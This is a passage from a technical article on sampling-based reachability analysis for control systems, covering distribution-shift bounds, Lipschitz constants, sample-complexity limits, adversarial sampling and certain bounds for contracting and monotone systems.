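| 0.1 | 1 | 1.84% | 20.0% | 21.8% |
| 1.4 | 11 | 3.34% | 1.4% | 4.8% |
| 2.5 | 51 | 7.54% | 0.8% | 8.3% |

As with the penalty ρ, trying several values costs one β for each.

### How informative the bound is

Campi and colleagues tested the bound on the convex hull of 500 random points in a disc of radius 1, allowing a shift of μ = 0.001. The best of 30 radii, $R$ = 0.023, gave a bound of 20.9% on the violation probability. They then looked for harmful shifts. Moving the probability near the edge of the disc onto the edge gave a violation probability of 7.2%, and moving points from just inside the hull to just outside it gave 11.8%. With 2,000 points and a shift of 0.0001, the bound was 6.6%, and the more harmful of the two shifts gave 3.7%. In these examples, the bound was within a factor of two of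 the violation probability that a shift of the allowed size could cause.

Pantazis and Chong fitted tubes to 1,000 trajectories of their two-state system, with Gaussian starting states and disturbances, and repeated this five times. They tested the tubes on 3,000 trajectories from a slightly different distribution, with the mean starting state moved by 0.01 in each coordinate and standard deviations about 5% larger. They calculated that μ = 0.0243 is large enough to cover this change. The measured violations stayed below the bound for all three tube shapes.

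This result may be barely informative. Pantazis and Chong do not state which $R$ they used. If it was 0.03, as in their shape experiment, the added term μ/$R$ is 0.81, and a bound above 81% is almost impossible to violate. Reducing the added term to 5% would require $R$ = 0.49, which is very large for this system. By the last steps, the disturbances spread the states with a standard deviation of less than 0.04 in any direction, so a disc around 1,000 of them has a radius of about 0.12. Protecting the states against moves of 0.49 would increase the radius to about 0.6 and the area about 25-fold. Pantazis and Chong note that the added term can grow a lot unless one tunes $R$, and they propose building the distribution shift into the fitting program.

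### Other ways to measure a shift

The Wasserstein distance suits small errors that affect every run. Suppose every simulated cart stops at a wall one metre away, but the real wall is a millimetre further. The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real end positions is 0.001 metres. The *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, is 1 because these positions do not overlap.

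If the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions is at most τ, then $V' \le V + \tau$ by definition, with no radius to choose. This bound works well for rare faults. If one real run in a thousand goes wrong and the rest behave as simulated, τ is 0.001 however far the faulty runs stray. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) gives guarantees for all real distributions within a chosen distance of the simulated one, measured by total variation or another f-divergence.

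Alternatively, if no event is more than $c$ times as likely in reality as in the simulation, then $V' \le cV$. This bound can become far too loose to be useful when the controller changes. Suppose the analyst draws each of 25 inputs uniformly, but the deployed controller always uses the top tenth of the range. Each step multiplies the ratio by at least 10, so $c$ is at least 10²⁵. Tubes built from prediction errors avoid this problem because their zonotopes already include every allowed input.

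The analyst cannot determine μ, τ or $c$ from simulated runs alone and needs some knowledge of the real system. If that knowledge comes from real runs, it may be simpler to use them as a hold-out set for the simulator's tube. If none of 59 real runs leaves the tube, $V'$ is at most 5% with 95% confidence. If there are only 20 runs and none leaves, the bound rises to 14%.

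## Can the probabilistic guarantee be turned into a certain one?

A bound on $V$ limits how often new runs end outside the estimated set, but not how far outside they end. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, illustrate this with the system $\dot x = x^2$, where a run that starts at $x_0$ reaches $x_0/(1-x_0t)$ at time $t$. Suppose the starting points are uniform between 0 and 1. At time 0.9 the reachable set extends from 0 to 10, but half of all runs end below 0.91 and 95% end below 6.55. The interval from 0 to 6.55 therefore has $V$ = 0.05 but leaves out more than a third of the reachable set.

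An interval fitted to 405 runs usually does much better. The largest of 405 starting points is 0.9975 on average, and a run from there reaches 9.76. But at time 0.99 the same run has reached only 80, while the reachable set extends to 100. $V$ is about 0.25% in both cases, because it depends only on which starting points the sample missed, not on how far the dynamics carry them.

The gaps, 0.24 and 20, are *Hausdorff distances*. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the largest distance from a point in either set to the other set. If analysts could bound the distance between the estimate and the true reachable set with certainty, they could enlarge the estimate by that bound in every direction and be sure that it contains every reachable state.

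### What a Lipschitz constant buys

The usual extra fact for this purpose is a *Lipschitz constant*. A function $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$|h(x)-h(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

Here $x$ can be the starting state and $h(x)$ how far outside the estimated set the run from $x$ ends, with negative values for runs that end inside. If $h$ equals $H > 0$ at some start, it must be positive at every allowed start closer than $H/L$ to that one. A larger violation therefore affects a larger region of starting states, so a small ε limits how large a violation can be.

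In their paper on hold-out testing, Dietrich and colleagues show that this limit is weak. They take starting states uniform in the unit ball in $n$ dimensions and let $h$ be a cone, $h(x) = H - L\|x\|$. It is positive within $H/L$ of the centre, which is a share $(H/L)^n$ of the ball. If this share equals ε, then

$$H = L\,\varepsilon^{1/n}.$$

With ε = 0.01, the cone is 0.10$L$ high in two dimensions and 0.46$L$ high in six. The table's last column shows how many clean hold-out runs are needed to reduce the height to 0.1$L$ at β = 10⁻⁹.

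| Dimension | Height at ε = 0.01 | ε needed for 0.1$L$ | Clean test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10$L$ | 10⁻² | 2,062 |
| 4 | 0.32$L$ | 10⁻⁴ | 207,000 |
| 6 | 0.46$L$ | 10⁻⁶ | 21 million |
| 12 | 0.68$L$ | 10⁻¹² | 21 trillion |

The peak can be higher still if it is on the edge of the ball, because about half of the cone then lies outside it. In two dimensions, the same ε allows a height of 0.14$L$ in this case.

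The effort required grows exponentially with the number of quantities that vary from run to run. Dietrich and colleagues describe it as exponential in the state dimension, but the two-state test system of Pantazis and Chong uses 52 random numbers per run. In 52 dimensions the cone for ε = 0.01 is 0.92$L$ high, so knowing that only 1% of runs violate the set barely helps.

An analyst who knows $L$ doesn't need random samples. Dietrich and colleagues describe a "sample and cover" method that spreads the starting states evenly and enlarges the estimate by $L$ times the largest distance from any allowed start to the nearest one tried. This removes both layers of probability because nothing is drawn at random. Bringing the enlargement down to γ takes on the order of $(L/\gamma)^n$ runs. A classical result in optimisation shows that no method can do better in the worst case, even if it uses earlier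 runs to choose later ones. A function may be flat except for one narrow cone, and every run that misses the cone returns the same value, which doesn't help in choosing the next run. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that removing one layer of probability takes about as many runs as removing both, and is rarely worth the extra runs.

### How many runs recover the set itself

Liu and colleagues studied how many independent runs it takes to recover the reachable set itself for systems $\dot x = F(x)$ without disturbances. Recovering the set at time $T$ to within a Hausdorff distance $r$ takes on the order of $(e^{LT}/r)^n$ runs, where $L$ is now the Lipschitz constant of $F$. No estimator that uses independent runs needs fewer in the worst case, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

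The result has three main assumptions. First, $F$ must have a Lipschitz constant $L$, which ensures that two runs starting a distance $s$ apart are at most $e^{LT}s$ apart at time $T$. The system $\dot x = x^2$ has no such constant over all states. Second, the sampling density must be at least a fraction $ρ$ of the uniform density everywhere in the initial set. Third, every point of the initial set must lie in a ball of radius $r_0$ contained in the set, which rules out thin parts.

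This last condition excludes any set with sharp corners, including the boxes that most engineers start from. However, the proof that enough runs suffice only requires that a small ball centred at any point of the initial set have at least $2^{-n}$ of its volume inside the set. A small ball centred at a corner of a box has exactly that fraction inside, so this half of the result should hold for boxes too.

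To prove that half, let $R$ be the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set. At most $(8e^{LT}R/r)^n$ balls of radius $r/2$ cover the reachable set. For each ball, all starts within $e^{-LT}r/2$ of a suitable starting state lead into it, so a run ends there with probability at least $q = \rho\,(e^{-LT}r/4R)^n$. The chance that $N$ runs all miss a given ball is at most $e^{-Nq}$. Adding this up over all the balls gives at most β if

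$$N \ge \frac{1}{q}\left[n\ln\frac{8e^{LT}R}{r} + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right].$$

If every ball contains an end state, every reachable state lies within $r$ of an end state, which bounds one direction of the Hausdorff distance by $r$. The other direction depends on how far the estimate extends beyond the reachable set. For a convex hull, this is determined by the depth of the dents and holes it fills in.

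The lower bound comes from two systems that are hard to tell apart. Both start in the same ball with a small round hole in it, but the hole is in a different place in each. The dynamics $\dot x = Lx$ magnify everything by $e^{LT}$. If the hole's radius is slightly more than $2e^{-LT}r$, it grows to slightly more than $2r$, and no single estimate can be within $r$ of both reachable sets. A run reveals which system is the real one only if it ends where the other system has its hole, which happens with probability of about $(2e^{-LT}r/R)^n$. Until then, the estimator can only guess. Below

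$$N = \frac12\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{2r}\right)^n\ln\frac{1}{2\beta}$$

runs, every estimator fails on at least one of the two systems with probability above β.

The table shows the results of both formulas for a uniform distribution with $R$ = 1, $r$ = 0.1, $LT$ = 1 and β = 10⁻⁹. For comparison, the second column gives the number of runs for a free ellipsoid with ε = 0.05.

| States | Ellipsoid, ε = 0.05 | Not enough in the worst case | Always enough |
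|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 814 | 1,850 | 372,000 |
| 4 | 1,099 | 342,000 | 5.9 billion |
| 6 | 1,510 | 63 million | 88 trillion |
| 8 | 2,048 | 12 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Liu and colleagues say that their two bounds match up to logarithmic factors, but they treat $n$ as fixed. With six states, the bounds differ by a factor of 1.4 million. The result therefore establishes the exponent but is much less useful for deciding how many runs a particular system needs.

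The lower bound also matters less for safety than it first appears. The two hard systems differ only in the position of a hole. An estimate that fills in both holes is inaccurate in Hausdorff distance but contains every reachable state, which is all a safety check requires. Liu and colleagues also point out that a particular system can be much easier than the worst case, because the difficulty depends on how much the dynamics expand volumes. A system that stretches the initial set in only one direction is easier than one that stretches it in all directions.

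### Aiming the runs at the edge

The lower bound of Liu and colleagues does not cover methods whose runs depend on one another. Lew and Pavone (2020) proposed one such method, *adversarial sampling*, in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*. It simulates a batch of random starts and computes the centre and spread of the end states. It then shifts each start in the direction that moves its end state away from the centre fastest, measured relative to the spread. It simulates the shifted starts, adds their end states to the earlier ones and repeats. The shifts require the gradient of the end state with respect to the start, which a plain simulator does not provide, so the analyst has to estimate it from extra runs. Since the scenario theorems require independent runs, the guarantee has to come from a hold-out set.

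Liu and colleagues compared adversarial with uniform sampling on simulated robot arms with two, three and four links. Each link adds an angle and a speed, so the arms have 4, 6 and 8 state variables. A weak controller tracked a planned motion for one second, and they estimated the reachable set as the convex hull of up to 3,000 end states. As the number of runs grows, the Hausdorff error falls roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the line's slope determines how many times more runs it takes to halve the error.

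| States | Slope, uniform | Runs to halve the error | Slope, adversarial | Runs to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.281 | 12 times as many | −0.354 | 7 times as many |
| 6 | −0.209 | 27 times as many | −0.270 | 13 times as many |
| 8 | −0.166 | 65 times as many | −0.222 | 23 times as many |

The worst-case theory gives slopes of −1/$n$, which are −0.25, −0.167 and −0.125 for the three arms. The error fell slightly faster than that even with uniform sampling. At 3,000 runs, adversarial sampling reduced the error by 39%, 36% and 31%. With only a few runs it sometimes increased the error, perhaps because the runs bunched together in a few extreme directions. The error grew only slowly with simulated time, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the controller. Three arms and 3,000 runs are too few to establish a scaling law, but in these tests the error still fell more slowly in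 higher dimensions with adversarial sampling.

### Padding the convex hull

Lew and Pavone proved that the convex hull of the sampled end states approaches the convex hull of the reachable set as the number of runs grows, but they did not show how close the two are after a given number of runs. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) pads the hull by a fixed distance $r$ in every direction, so that with confidence 1 − β it contains every reachable state. This guarantee has no violation level ε, but it can still fail if the sample is unlucky, with probability at most β.

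The analyst has to know a Lipschitz constant for the whole map from start to end state, and a lower bound on the probability of sampling near each point on the boundary of the initial set. The theorem also requires the boundary of the reachable set to come from the boundary of the initial set. This holds, for example, when the dynamics are smooth, there are no disturbances and only the starting state varies.

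In a test with two states and a neural-network controller, Lew and colleagues calculated that 1,400 starts on the boundary are enough for a padding of 0.02 at β = 10⁻⁴, if the Lipschitz constant is 1. Such a number can be derived for a square initial set with side 0.5, whose perimeter can be divided into 100 pieces of length 0.02. The probability that a given piece contains none of the 1,400 starts is 0.99¹⁴⁰⁰, or 7.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the probability that any piece is empty is at most 7.7 × 10⁻⁵. If no piece is empty, every start on the perimeter is within 0.02 of a sampled start, and because the Lipschitz constant is 1, the two end states are also within 0.02 of each other. For a six-dimensional box with the same side, the same argument requires about 210 billion starts.

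Smooth dynamics reduce this number considerably. Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set*, prove that if the sampled starts leave gaps of at most δ on the boundary of the initial set, the error of the hull is at most

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\bar L}{r_0}+\bar H\right)\delta^2.$$

Here $\bar L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the map from start to end state, $\bar H$ is the Lipschitz constant of its derivative, and $r_0$ is the radius of a ball that can roll along the initial set's boundary both inside and outside. The square arises because a smooth boundary is nearly flat close to its outermost point in any direction, so a boundary point δ to the side falls short by only about δ² in that direction. For a unit disc that does not change over time, gaps of 0.1 cause an error of at most 0.005. In a spacecraft planning problem with uncertain mass and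 force, 100 sampled cases guaranteed an error of at most 0.025, whereas a bound using only the Lipschitz constant would have required 3,300 for the same guarantee.

All these counts grow quickly if the disturbance changes at every time step. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, avoid this growth for systems of the form $\dot x = f(t,x) + g(t,x)\,w$. To move the state as far as possible in one direction, the disturbance must push as hard as it can at every moment, and the equations determine which way to push. A single initial direction therefore determines each extreme trajectory. With two states, these initial directions form a circle, however finely the simulation divides time. But the method needs the formulas for $f$ and $g$ and their derivatives, so it does not work for a black box. It also assumes as many disturbances as states, although Lew and colleagues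 describe an approximate version for fewer.

### Bounds on how runs spread apart

A *discrepancy function* bounds the distance between two trajectories at each later time, given the distance between their starts. Suppose this distance is known to at most double. A tube of radius 0.02 around a simulated trajectory then contains every trajectory that starts within 0.01 of it, and finitely many such tubes cover the whole initial set. Liu and colleagues name DryVR, a verification tool for automotive systems, as an example of this approach. If $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then $e^{Lt}$ times the initial distance is always a discrepancy function, but this bound can be far too loose.

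The tubes give certainty only if the discrepancy function is valid. If that function is estimated from simulated pairs, as in Smith and colleagues' drone race, the guarantee is again probabilistic. Lew and Pavone likewise warn that Lipschitz constants estimated from samples may be too low.

In a *contracting* system, runs that receive the same disturbances move closer together. The test system of Pantazis and Chong is contracting because each step multiplies the distance between two such runs by at most 0.983, which reduces it to at most 65% of its initial value after 25 steps. Without disturbances, a state at the origin stays there, so a run that starts within 0.75 of the origin ends within 0.49 of it. The 25 disturbances together add at most 1.45, so all states reachable at step 25 lie within 1.94 of the origin. This bound is certain and needs no simulation, but computing it requires the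 system's equations.

In a *monotone* system, raising any starting value or disturbance never lowers any state. Two runs, one with everything at its minimum and one with everything at its maximum, therefore give a box that is certain to contain the reachable set. The earlier sum of 12 disturbances is monotone, and two runs give its exact reachable set, from −12 to 12, whereas 1,510 random runs gave a half-width of only 6.7. If some influences raise a state and others lower it, a related technique for *mixed-monotone* systems separates the two kinds. The analyst has to know the direction of every influence, but can often work it out from physics without the equations. For example, putting more heat into a tank does not make it colder.

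Dietrich and colleagues judge that a certain guarantee is rarely worth the computation it takes. This seems right for a black box with many uncertain quantities and no known structure, but it is too pessimistic for a system with two or three uncertain quantities and a trustworthy Lipschitz constant. For a monotone system, a certain guarantee takes less computation than a probabilistic one.

### When a small ε is enough

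A small ε is adequate when violations are tolerable at the rate ε allows and the real system behaves like the sampled one. Suppose a warehouse robot makes 1,000 trips a day, and someone has to restart it whenever it leaves its tube. With ε = 0.001, this happens at most about once a day on average, and 20,700 test runs without a violation are enough to establish that bound at β = 10⁻⁹. Few companies would pay for a stronger guarantee.

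If leaving the tube could kill someone, the same robot would need a far smaller ε. It makes 3.65 million trips in ten years, so keeping the total risk below 1% requires ε of about 2.7 × 10⁻⁹, which would take 7.6 billion clean runs. At three seconds each, a thousand processor threads could simulate them in about nine months. But at this level the simulator is the weak point. If one real trip in a million goes wrong in a way that the simulator cannot reproduce, the real risk per trip is several hundred times the bound.

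Combinations that are rare in the simulation can also be common in reality. In Pantazis and Chong's test system, independent pushes mostly cancel out, so near the origin, where tanh is almost linear, the second coordinate at step 25 has a standard deviation of about 0.063. Its largest value in 1,510 runs is typically about 0.2. If $w_1$ stays at −0.05 and $w_2$ at 0.05 throughout, the same coordinate reaches about 0.41. A steady crosswind would be enough to cause this. An opponent who times the pushes perfectly can push the coordinate to about 0.48.

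ε provides no protection against such an opponent, who can cause the missed outcomes on every run. Reducing ε from 5% to 0.1% would move the edge of the fitted set only slightly towards 0.48. The contraction argument does hold against the opponent, but its disc of radius 1.94 extends about four times as far as the worst case in this coordinate, so it could easily raise false alarms.

An engineer can leave only some of the uncertainties to sampling. The tubes built from prediction errors in the previous section do this by sampling only the noise and the model's errors. For a black box, an engineer could run a grid of cases for the two or three quantities that an opponent controls, add a margin from a known Lipschitz constant, and sample the remaining uncertainties at random. The grid stays small as long as the opponent controls few quantities, and ε then refers only to events that really are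 random.
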